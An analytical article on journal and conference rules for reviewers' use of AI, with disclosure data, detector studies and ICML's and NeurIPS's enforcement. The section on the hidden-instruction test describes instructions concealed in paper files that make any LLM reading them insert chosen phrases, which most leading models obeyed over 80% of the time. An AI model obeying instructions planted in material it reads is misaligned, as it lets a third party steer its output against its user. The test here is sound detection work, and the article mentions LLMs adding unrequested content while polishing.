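The JAMA Network requires reviewers to answer a question about AI use but advises them not to enter confidential manuscripts or their own reviews into AI models, according to *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a published reply to a reader's letter. A reviewer who truthfully answers yes is therefore often admitting to something the network advised against. BioRender, a scientific illustration company that runs a checker of journals' AI policies, lists basic grammar and spelling tools as exempt from JAMA's requirements. That entry seems written mainly for authors, so a reviewer could not safely rely on it.

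Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, used to forbid reviewers from using AI to assist in the scientific review. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies*, from the journals of the Malaysian university UMT, still reproduces the old wording. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* now lets reviewers use AI in a supporting role, for example to improve the language and structure of a report or to search for background literature. They may use only private tools, which do not keep, share or learn from what users enter, and may not upload any part of the manuscript even to those.

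Elsevier's reviewers should disclose in the review itself any AI tool they used and why, but need not disclose basic checks of spelling and grammar. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) offers them a model statement with blanks for the tool and the reason. It ends with the reviewer taking full responsibility for "my critical assessment and feedback on this manuscript". The manuscript's authors may also read a statement in the review, whereas an answer on a submission form can stay with the editor. Authors who know that AI helped can check more carefully whether a criticism fits their paper, though some will use the statement as an excuse to dismiss a harsh review.

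*Generative AI (including ChatGPT)*, the policy of the physics publisher IOP Publishing, is a useful comparison because its limits are unusually exact. Reviewers may use generative AI to correct, clarify or restructure the language of a report, or to translate a finished report into English. They may not use it to analyse or summarise the manuscript, to generate references, or to write any part of the report beyond refining its language. They should disclose any use for language editing or translation, with no exception for spelling.

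| What the reviewer uses AI for | JAMA Network | Elsevier | IOP Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling in a finished review | Unclear | Allowed, no declaration | Allowed, should declare |
| Rewriting the review more clearly | Advised against | Allowed in a private tool, should declare | Allowed, should declare |
| Searching for background literature | Unclear | Allowed in a private tool, should declare | May not generate references |
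| Finding weaknesses in an uploaded manuscript | Advised against | Banned | Banned |

So a scientist who reviews for both Elsevier and IOP Publishing could correct the spelling in two reviews with the same program and have to declare it only to IOP Publishing. The limits of Elsevier's exemption are also unclear. Elsevier tells authors to declare AI use that makes substantive changes to sentence structure, but gives reviewers no such explanation. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to fix the grammar and it rewrites half the sentences, she could reasonably think that she had only run a grammar check.

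### What 48 medical journals allow

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the reviewer policies of 111 journals and conferences between 1 and 27 May 2026. The 48 medical journals were the eight most cited in each of six clinical fields. Of these, 28 (58%) prohibited reviewers from using AI and 18 (38%) partly allowed it. The neurology journal *Brain* had no policy, and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* runs AI-assisted reviewing itself. The other 63 venues were AI conferences, and only 21% of them prohibited reviewers from using AI.

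Fifteen of the 18 partial policies barred reviewers from uploading the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues recorded a disclosure requirement only at the other three journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *Neuro-Oncology*. This probably understates how many reviewers ought to disclose. The researchers recorded such details only for partial policies, so *JAMA*, which has a ban and also asks about use, is listed only as having a ban. ICMJE's recommendation may also apply at journals whose own policies don't mention disclosure. Still, leading medical journals put more effort into keeping manuscripts out of AI tools than into finding out how reviewers used those tools.

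Elsevier titles, including *The Lancet* and six of its sister journals, account for 15 of the 28 bans, and JAMA Network titles account for another five. Individual journals can keep stricter rules than their publisher, but if the Elsevier titles have since adopted Elsevier's more permissive policy, the number of bans in the sample has fallen by more than half. *PLOS Medicine* (2026) also announced changes to its publisher's AI policies on 2 December 2026, so the May figures may be going out of date quickly.

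An earlier survey of the top 100 medical journals found that 46 banned AI in peer review and 32 allowed limited use (AJMC, 2024), so 59% of the journals with a rule banned it. In May 2026 the share was 60%. The two samples differ, but it seems that journals without a rule have become rare and that the split between bans and limited permission has hardly changed.

### What JAMA's reviewers declared

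Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined AI use declared by authors and reviewers at the 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Reviewers declared AI use most often at *JAMA Network Open* (0.9%) and *JAMA Psychiatry* (0.8%). Among reviewers from the United Kingdom, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers do not report the number of reviews or an overall rate for reviewers, but the overall rate must be below 0.9% because that was the highest rate at any journal.

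Reviewers who declared AI use took an average of 12.6 days to return their reviews, and the others took 11.8. The difference doesn't show that AI slowed reviewers down, because times varied widely in both groups and can include days when a reviewer isn't working on the manuscript. It also doesn't support the idea that reviewers who declared AI use were rushing.

Because the network requires an answer, forgetting to add a statement can't explain the low rate. Reviewers who used AI and did not declare it either answered falsely or thought the question did not cover what they had done. Perlis and colleagues think under-reporting is likely, and suggest that few reviewers disclosed AI use because the network's guidance forbids such use. This could mean that reviewers obeyed the guidance or that they broke it and did not disclose it.

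### Why half of reviewers can be users

The figure of about half comes from a survey of 1,645 active researchers by Frontiers, a publisher of open-access journals. *AI in peer review* (Frontiers, 2025) reports that 53% of reviewers had tried AI during peer review, mostly for tasks such as polishing a report, summarising parts of a manuscript or organising feedback. About 19% had used it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

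The figures differ mainly because Frontiers counted people who had ever used AI in reviewing, at any journal, while the JAMA Network asked about particular reviews for its own journals. If 53 of 100 reviewers use AI, but each does so in only one review out of ten, then only about 5% of reviews involve AI.

It is also unclear how often reviewers used AI. Frontiers describes the 53% as having "tried" AI, but reports that 61% of reviewers with up to five years' experience and 45% of those with at least fifteen use it "regularly". Those two figures lie on either side of 53%, so either nearly everyone who tried AI became a regular user or the article uses "tried" and "regularly" for the same answer.

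Other differences have the same effect. The JAMA Network's figures begin in September 2023, when fewer people used chatbots. Its reviewers knew that the network advised against AI, and many may have complied while using AI for journals that allow it. Their answers also went to a journal that knew their names, while people risk nothing by admitting AI use in a general survey. Researchers interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Frontiers has a stake in the result. In April 2026 it used the survey to argue that journals' policies should catch up with what reviewers already do (Library Learning Space, 2026).

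These differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the network's reviewers resembled those in the survey and all answered truthfully, each reviewer who uses AI would have had to use it in fewer than one JAMA review out of fifty. Use could be that rare if the advice against AI worked extremely well, but evidence from another medical publisher suggests that such rules do not work that well.

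### What a detector found in cancer journals

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) looked for AI use in the text of reviews instead of asking reviewers about it. They ran 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024 through an AI-text detector. The detector came from Pangram Labs, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

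The detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments from 2024, or 4.8%. Few of these flags are likely to be false positives. The detector flagged only four of 12,908 comments written before ChatGPT's release, or 0.03%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about two human-written comments in 2024. This estimate assumes that reviewers who don't use AI still write as they did in 2022, but even ten times as many false positives would leave more than 300 correct flags.

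The number of AI-written comments the detector missed is unknown. The detector also could not distinguish a review that an LLM wrote from one that an LLM translated or edited. The 4.8% therefore estimates how often AI shaped a review's wording, not how often it supplied the criticisms.

The association's journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale write that detections then fell by more than 50%, "from 46 to 34", but that is a fall of only 26%. One of the figures could be a misprint, or the percentage could refer to the share of comments flagged rather than their number. In that case, the total number of comments would have had to grow by almost half in a single quarter. The full quarterly data would resolve the discrepancy but do not seem to have been published.

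The choice between the two figures affects how much credit the ban deserves. If the counts are right and the number of comments was steady, a change at least as large as the one from 46 to 34 would occur by chance about one time in five. A fall of more than half would be much less likely to occur by chance. Either way, detections soon began rising again. The 348 flags in 2024 averaged 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number before the ban. Use might have grown even faster without a ban, but the study had no comparison journals to test this.

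The cancer journals also make a better comparison for *JAMA*'s figures than the Frontiers survey does. Both publishers restricted AI use by reviewers of medical research, their data cover overlapping periods, and both seem to have counted reviews, not people who had ever used AI. If *JAMA*'s reviewers used AI to word their reviews as often as the cancer association's did, they declared fewer than one in five of those uses. That is a large assumption, since cancer researchers may differ from *JAMA*'s reviewers, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

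### Why so few reviewers say yes

Reviewers may fail to declare AI use because they fear a penalty, don't know what they have to declare, or think using AI for editing doesn't count. Evidence about authors helps to separate these explanations, because medical journals generally let authors use AI, so an author who declares it usually isn't admitting a breach.

Authors also under-report their AI use. BMJ Group has required them to disclose it since April 2024, but AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts came with a disclosure. Earlier studies found rates of use from 28% to 76%, but some asked researchers about their work in general, which is partly the same problem as with the Frontiers survey. The cancer association's data are more direct. Its detector flagged 23% of abstracts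 in 2024, and Price quotes *Nature*'s report that less than 25% of authors, apparently those whose text had been flagged, disclosed their AI use although the association required it.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a disclosure in only six of 195 published *JAMA Network Open* articles that a detector had flagged. This 3.1% disclosure rate probably makes concealment look more common than it was. Some of the articles date from before the journal asked about AI, and the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before such tools were in common use. The search for disclosures also relied on a list of names such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool".

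Authors under-report AI use that journals permit, so fear of formal punishment can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute to under-reporting by reviewers at journals with a ban. At the JAMA Network, authors declared AI use in 2.7% of manuscripts, at least three times the rate among reviewers. Reviewers face a stricter rule, but they may also use AI less than authors do, and that alone could account for the difference. The cancer association's detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections, compared with 4.8% of reviewer comments.

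People can also fear embarrassment where no rule would penalize them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026), an opinion paper by a Japanese obstetrician, suggests that authors worry a well-polished manuscript will score lower if they admit that AI helped. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of editors in health professions education, warns that researchers risk their reputations by disclosing inappropriately. Reviewers have a similar reason for caution, because the editor who reads their declaration may later handle papers they submit.

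Where publishers' rules conflict, reviewers may fail to disclose AI use because they don't know when they should. Early-career researchers told Frontiers that they did not know what journals allow. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical education editors rarely see disclosures and think it is unclear when authors should make them. Confusion explains less at the JAMA Network, which asks each reviewer directly about AI use. But Perlis and colleagues describe that question as covering AI use in "preparation" of the review, and a reviewer who had a chatbot smooth a finished report might think that this doesn't count.

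The belief that editing doesn't count is harder to test, because people who hold it file no declaration to study. Many authors evidently don't share it. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, a conference abstract by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues on the same BMJ submissions, reports that 87% of the authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing. But if editing is also the most common use among those who didn't disclose, the belief could still explain most of the missing declarations. Detectors can't show whether it does, because they flag edited and fully generated reviews alike.

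The three explanations call for different remedies, so journals would benefit from knowing which matters most, but they cannot learn this from a yes-or-no question. People may answer more accurately about particular tools or tasks, as some of the surveyed federal judges did. A review form could list tasks such as correcting spelling, rewriting sentences, searching the literature, summarising the manuscript and finding weaknesses, and ask reviewers to tick those in which they used AI. If many ticked the first two, the journal would learn that earlier answers had mostly reflected reviewers' views about editing. The list would do less to address reviewers' fear unless the journal also promised not to punish them for what they ticked.

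### What an editor can do with the answer

It is much more useful for an editor to know that an LLM suggested a reviewer's criticisms or verdict than that it corrected the punctuation. Fichtl and colleagues had three LLMs review 50 papers submitted to an AI conference, and all three gave much higher scores than human reviewers did. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, gave an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. The other two averaged 7.9 and barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an editor with one enthusiastic review and one critical review would want to know if an LLM had suggested the favorable verdict.

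LLMs can also find real problems. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for a human reviewer, and covered 46% of the concerns that counted as essential under the researchers' classification. Fichtl and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own assessment first, then consult the AI for things they missed. This order would reduce the risk that the AI's list steers the reviewer's opinion, and a disclosure could state that the reviewer followed it. But the reviewer would have to give the AI the manuscript, which Elsevier and IOP Publishing both prohibit. A journal could permit this by providing its own secure tool, and Panda reports that Elsevier is working on AI support for reviewers within its editorial systems.

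A truthful declaration does not guarantee a careful review. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) reports that PREreview, a website where researchers review preprints (papers made public before journal review), has found apparently AI-written reviews that carry no declaration. The site has also noticed people who declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews in quick succession. These reviewers have followed the disclosure rule, but the site must still decide whether anyone read the papers. PREreview is expanding its policy and wants to make AI use clear "without being punitive".

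Journals have few ways to check a declaration and weak penalties for a false one. If a reviewer declares "I used AI to improve the language", the editor cannot verify that the reviewer used it for nothing else. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) addresses this problem. IOP Publishing warns that it may disregard some or all of a review if the reviewer misuses AI. That protects authors from a bad review, but they must then wait while the editor finds a replacement. Vasiliki Mollaki, whose 2024 article Fichtl and colleagues discuss, wants publishers to investigate undisclosed AI use and exclude the reviewers responsible. Exclusion would stop repeat offenders at that journal, but it may not deter people who use a chatbot to save time, since reviewing is mostly unpaid and they may not mind doing less of it.

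## Machine learning conferences: agreed limits and hidden tests

The large machine learning conferences have tried harder than medical journals to find out whether reviewers follow their AI rules. For its 2026 meeting, one conference required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM. Another let authors and reviewers choose limits in advance. Two planted hidden instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke the rules. The one that has published its results found very reliable evidence against about 500 reviewers this way, but it probably missed most of those who broke the rules.

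Computer science conferences publish full papers and can matter as much to a career as journals do. Several reviewers assess each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, supervises them and recommends a decision. Many reviewers also have their own papers under review at the same conference. The organisers can therefore punish a reviewer in a way that medical journals seldom can, with a desk rejection, which means rejecting the reviewer's own paper without judging its scientific merit.

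### ICLR's disclosure rule

For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of an LLM in their reviews, even to improve the grammar. They could use one if they kept the paper confidential and took responsibility for whatever the LLM wrote. If a reviewer broke these rules, ICLR could desk-reject the reviewer's own submissions. ICLR told authors to disclose LLM use in the paper and on the submission form, but it did not tell reviewers where to disclose theirs or in how much detail.

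In November 2025 authors began complaining about poor reviews that LLMs seemed to have written. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could test them. Pangram Labs, whose detector the cancer journals had used, announced that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated. ICLR (2025) responded that it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for people to examine. It said it would punish reviewers for false claims and invented references, and it asked authors who received such reviews to send evidence confidentially to their area chairs.

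ICLR later reported that it had run two detectors of LLM-generated text on all 76,139 reviews behind its final decisions. The organisers told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one possible sign of a poor review, much as they would if a review were too short. ICLR planned to drop reviewers from future conferences if area chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews as poor.

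The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had help with the writing but whose judgments were reasonable. That is a sensible way to judge a review, but it left the disclosure rule largely unenforced. If a reviewer broke the rule by having an LLM write a sound review without disclosing it, the likely consequence was that an area chair read the review more closely. ICLR was stricter with authors and rejected papers for extensive undisclosed use. Its account of the review process omits the number of reviewers who disclosed using an LLM, so readers cannot tell whether the rule produced more honest answers than the question on the JAMA Network's form.

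### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two small surveys of past reviewers that the organisers ran before the 2026 conference. In the second, which 74 of 500 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing LLMs. Across both surveys, about 40% said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. The organisers wrote two rules because they decided that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field.

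Policy A prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, explore related work and polish a review they have written. They may upload the paper to tools that do not train on it and that limit how long they keep it. They may not delegate judgment, which ICML illustrates with requests for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline of the review. Under Policy B, a reviewer may therefore ask an LLM what a theorem means but not whether it is important.

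To match papers with reviewers, ICML first asked authors whether they required Policy A or would allow Policy B. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track required Policy A. ICML then asked reviewers for their preference, and 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B and 50% would accept either. Anyone who required Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it too. Finally, ICML assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and about 63% were assigned Policy A. Papers that required Policy A went only to these reviewers, while other papers could have reviewers under either policy.

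Only a paper's authors could see which policy they had chosen, and only each reviewer could see which one they had to follow. Authors who required Policy A knew that all their reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs. Authors who allowed Policy B did not know which of their reviewers could use one and were not told afterwards whether any had, and area chairs did not know either.

ICML thus relied on advance consent, whereas ICLR relied on disclosure. Consent protects confidentiality better, because an author who objects to uploading can prevent it. But it helps less in judging the finished review, because under Policy B neither the authors nor the area chair can tell whether an LLM suggested a criticism or a verdict. One advantage of this secrecy is that area chairs cannot discount a careful review merely because the reviewer was allowed to use an LLM.

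Agarwal and colleagues conceded before the conference that parts of Policy B were "not realistically enforceable", including the requirement to use privacy-compliant tools. They expected to trust reviewers on this, as conferences have always trusted reviewers to keep papers confidential. They had a stronger check for Policy A.

### How the hidden-instruction test works

A hidden-instruction test uses text that human readers do not see but that makes an LLM leave a recognisable phrase in its output. ICML's organisers describe theirs in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's file they hid an instruction telling any LLM that read it to include both phrases in the review. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person read every flagged review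 to check that the reviewer had not noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in an LLM's answer word for word could therefore still go undetected.

The evidence is strong because the phrases are drawn at random. An AI-text detector relies on how people and LLMs usually write, so it may repeatedly flag an innocent reviewer whose natural style resembles an LLM's. People's styles also change as they read more AI-written text. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by having the organisers choose the phrases independently of what the reviewer writes. A reviewer who sounds like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to use two phrases drawn at random for that paper. The method produced no false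 positives when tested on more than ten thousand reviews.

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. The chance of a wrong flag is somewhat higher, because a long review may happen to contain several phrases from the dictionary. If every review contained eight of them, each would have 28 pairs that could match, and the chance of at least one wrong flag among the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews would be about one in 10,000, the same figure ICML gives.

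An ordinary detector would produce far more false accusations than the hidden phrases. The one used on the cancer journals' reviews had a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, which is very good for a detector. If ICML had run it on 80,000 human-written reviews, it would have wrongly flagged about 24, and each flag could have led to the rejection of an innocent reviewer's paper. With the hidden phrases, ICML could expect to repeat the whole Policy A check thousands of times before a coincidence produced one false accusation.

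The guarantee covers only coincidental matches. Two matching phrases show that an LLM processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but not how much of the assessment came from the LLM. Under Policy A this doesn't matter, because any LLM use is a breach.

### The penalties

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to follow Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

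ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. Of the 506 reviewers who broke the rules, 398 had been nominated this way, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not nominated for any active submission, so ICML rejected no papers over their breaches.

The penalty therefore depended more on whether reviewers had a paper at stake than on what they had done. It also fell on co-authors, most of whom had presumably followed the rules. Group responsibility is partly justified here because the authors had put the reviewer forward and reviewing was a condition of submitting. But a doctoral student who was third author on a rejected paper could hardly have supervised a senior colleague's reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the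 reviewers' intentions. Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the breach and accept responsibility.

### What the test missed

The organisers say the test may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and copies its answer. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum. The test would probably miss the reviewer in the opening example, who wrote up an LLM's points in his own words.

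Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, and excluded anyone ICML had already caught. Even so, 165 of 732 Policy A reviewers (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. They also ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews from each of two groups of reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
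| Reviews flagged by the hidden-instruction test | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a prohibited use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews Pangram did not class as human-written (randomly assigned reviewers) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

About 11,000 reviewers were under Policy A, so the test caught roughly 5% of them. If 22.5% of the reviewers it didn't catch also used an LLM, it caught about one rule-breaker in six. That estimate is rough because only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey. Of those who did, 41% had received the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers, but weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the result. Rule-breakers may also have been less willing to reply. Pangram's much higher figure suggests that the survey underestimates LLM use, unless Pangram was wrong far more often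 than in other tests.

The hidden-phrase test can't show whether a reviewer broke Policy B. Reviewers under that policy may upload the paper to an LLM and have it polish their review, so the phrases could appear because of permitted polishing or because the LLM wrote the whole review. ICML put the phrases in Policy B papers too and flagged about 2.9% of some 34,000 reviews, but took no action.

As a result, a Policy A reviewer could have a paper rejected for pasting in one LLM-written paragraph, while the test would in practice not catch a Policy B reviewer who delegated the entire judgment. Reviewers who expect to be tempted to use an LLM now have a reason to choose Policy B at the next conference, whatever they think of LLMs.

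### Why reviewers crossed the line

In the survey, 24.2% of Policy B reviewers said they had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. A larger share, 40.7%, said they had used one to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy does not mention. Checking a proof seems closer to assessing a paper than to understanding it, but a reviewer could reasonably disagree.

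Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, lack of time, and uncertainty about what the policy allowed. One felt that an LLM had sometimes influenced the final judgment. Both policies were meant to prevent such influence, which only the reviewer could notice.

Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers could record how they used an LLM, similar to the list of tasks that medical journals could offer. They want conferences to make such disclosures normal and free of stigma. An area chair who learned from the form that an LLM had checked a theorem could ask someone to check it again. The form would suit Policy B, which allows most of the uses reviewers would record, but under Policy A it would have the same problem as the funders' bans.

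ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, although their recommendations carry more weight than any single review. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM. Nearly half of those who described their use said they had used it to combine the reviewers' views during the discussion of a paper. If an LLM understated one reviewer's objection at that stage, it could affect the decision as much as an LLM-written review, and neither the authors nor the reviewer would know.

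### Did the policy affect decisions?

ICML also tested whether the choice of policy affected papers' chances of acceptance. Among papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the organisers moved 1,686 at random to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of those it left. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Reviews of papers left under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews very slightly higher.

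A second comparison covered 940 papers, each reviewed by both kinds of randomly assigned reviewer. The Policy B reviews were again a little longer, but scores, reviewers' confidence and area chairs' ratings were practically the same.

The choice of policy made almost no difference on average, which should reassure authors who did not know which one their reviewers followed. The result is weaker evidence that LLM use is harmless. Many reviewers under Policy A used LLMs anyway, and some papers left under Policy B had reviewers bound by Policy A. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to Policy A and 37% for the others, so the move seems to have changed how only about one review in five was written. If LLM use raised or lowered scores, the comparison would show perhaps a fifth of the real effect. Individual decisions could also have changed in opposite directions,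 leaving the averages similar.

### When a person writes and an LLM polishes

Policy B and many journals' rules depend on telling a polished review from a generated one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* tested whether detectors can do this. The researchers took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points into full reviews, or write new reviews of the same papers. They then ran five detectors on the resulting collection of about 50,000 reviews.

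The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8% of fully generated reviews. Pangram flagged none of the purely human ones and GPTZero flagged 1%. But on the harder part of the collection, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts, they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI", even though both also have a "mixed" label. The best of the three free detectors caught only about 70% of generated reviews there and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

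An error rate of 3% is tolerable if a flag only prompts someone to reread the review, but far too high if a flag leads to punishment. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, all of them polished within the rules, that rate would mean 2,250 false accusations. Detectors are also poor at enforcing a complete ban. Pangram classed about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human, so most reviewers who broke a ban by polishing would go undetected.

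The study also casts doubt on the claim that LLMs wrote 21% of ICLR's reviews. When an LLM expanded a reviewer's own points into a full review, Pangram classed more than 90% of the results as "AI" and only a few as "mixed". The 21% may therefore include many reviews in which people supplied the criticisms, so ICLR's decision to leave the final judgment to area chairs seems wise.

Polishing is also a less clear category than the rules imply. LLMs sometimes added new content when asked only to improve the writing, particularly when they were given the paper and not explicitly told to preserve the substance. Policy B allows a reviewer to upload the paper to an LLM and to have it polish the review, so a reviewer who does both in one conversation may submit a criticism she never made. Her statement that she used an LLM only for polishing would be sincere but wrong. ICML warns reviewers to watch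 for embellishments.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has nevertheless used Pangram to punish authors. In 2026 its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to do substantially all the writing. NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 of these submissions, or 18.4%. The organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged. They rejected a paper if the share was at least 90%, or at least 80% with other grounds for suspicion. If the authors had denied using AI or left out the required declaration, the threshold was 50%. This lower threshold applied to 22 papers.

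Authors who had disclosed AI use thus got more benefit of the doubt than authors who had not. This is a useful incentive to disclose, and few rules for reviewers offer one. But the method would work poorly on reviews. A few detector errors hardly matter in a paper with dozens of passages, but the reviews in the five-detector study averaged about 350 words, and most fitted into a single passage of the detector's usual size.

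### Matching the evidence to the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that conferences need to know whether a reviewer broke their particular rules, but the detectors they have been using estimate only whether an LLM wrote the text. Most rules forbid pasting a confidential paper into a public chatbot, for example, but a detector cannot detect this if the reviewer then personally writes every word of the review.

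ICML's hidden phrases illustrate their point, since they are close to proof of a breach under Policy A but not under Policy B.

Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, and false positives remain a danger when breaches are rare. In their example, a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers. About four in five flags are correct if 5% of papers break the rule, but more than half are wrong if only 1% do. The organisers would see only the flagged papers, so they could not tell which case applied.

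Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want conferences to decide, before they see any cases, what rate of false accusations they will tolerate. They also propose three changes. Disclosures should name the task, the tool, the stage of the work and the person who checked the result. Reviewers should have approved tools that keep logs, so that organisers need not guess what happened from a review's wording. Anyone accused should be able to see and contest the evidence, and heavier penalties should require stronger evidence.

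The proposal would make disclosures useful as evidence, since organisers could check them against the review and its log. But reviewers who know their statements may be used this way have a reason to disclose less. The researchers recognise this and want conferences to settle in advance how they will use declarations. They also warn that detailed records of how someone works are invasive, and that an approved tool's logs, like New York's, miss use through private accounts. The framework is still a proposal, and the work it requires would fall on volunteer organisers who already handle tens of thousands of papers.

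ICML met part of this standard. Its test had a very low error rate, a person checked each flag, and the organisers applied penalties only where the evidence fitted the rule. But they published the error rate of 0.0001 in an update, after announcing the rejections.

### NeurIPS and the objection to hidden tests

For its main track in 2026, NeurIPS barred reviewers from sharing submissions with any LLM it had not approved. Its handbook also prohibits reviewers from using LLMs, except for the conference's own tool on papers where NeurIPS specifically allows it. Reviewers must confirm on the review form that they followed these rules. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) says reviewers may still consult chatbots for background research, but the handbook's wording seems to exclude this.

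NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and some reviewers found them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected publicly to "a trap that presumes bad faith". He argued that treating reviewers as suspects does not build a healthy reviewing culture. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the instructions a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems. She said people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the visible point of failure.

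Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, replied that hidden instructions were feasible and had identified hundreds of reviewers breaking the rules. He reported "overwhelming support" from researchers, who he said were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

Shah's reply shows that the test works and is popular with many researchers, but a popular test can still damage trust. A better answer to Auer is that authors also rely on the relationship he wants to protect. They hand over unpublished work on the promise that reviewers will read it themselves, and at ICML more than a fifth of the Policy A reviewers surveyed admitted breaking their promise not to use an LLM. Reviewers who keep the promise also don't have to do anything to pass the test, whereas an AI-text detector puts every reviewer at some risk of a false accusation.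 Auer's objection is stronger against keeping the test secret than against checking reviewers, just as drivers accept speed cameras more readily when they know that the road has them.

A conference can announce that it checks without explaining how. ICML told reviewers in December 2025 that it planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use. Its method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, yet it still caught 506 people. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. That is a fair reason to withhold the details, but a conference can still give a general warning.

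Secrecy also put innocent authors at risk. NeurIPS forbids authors to hide instructions that would sway an LLM's review, so a reviewer who finds hidden text may suspect the author of breaking this rule. Auer initially rejected one paper for this reason and changed his decision only after finding similar text in a second paper. He thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but this could not help an author whose reviewer never contacted them.

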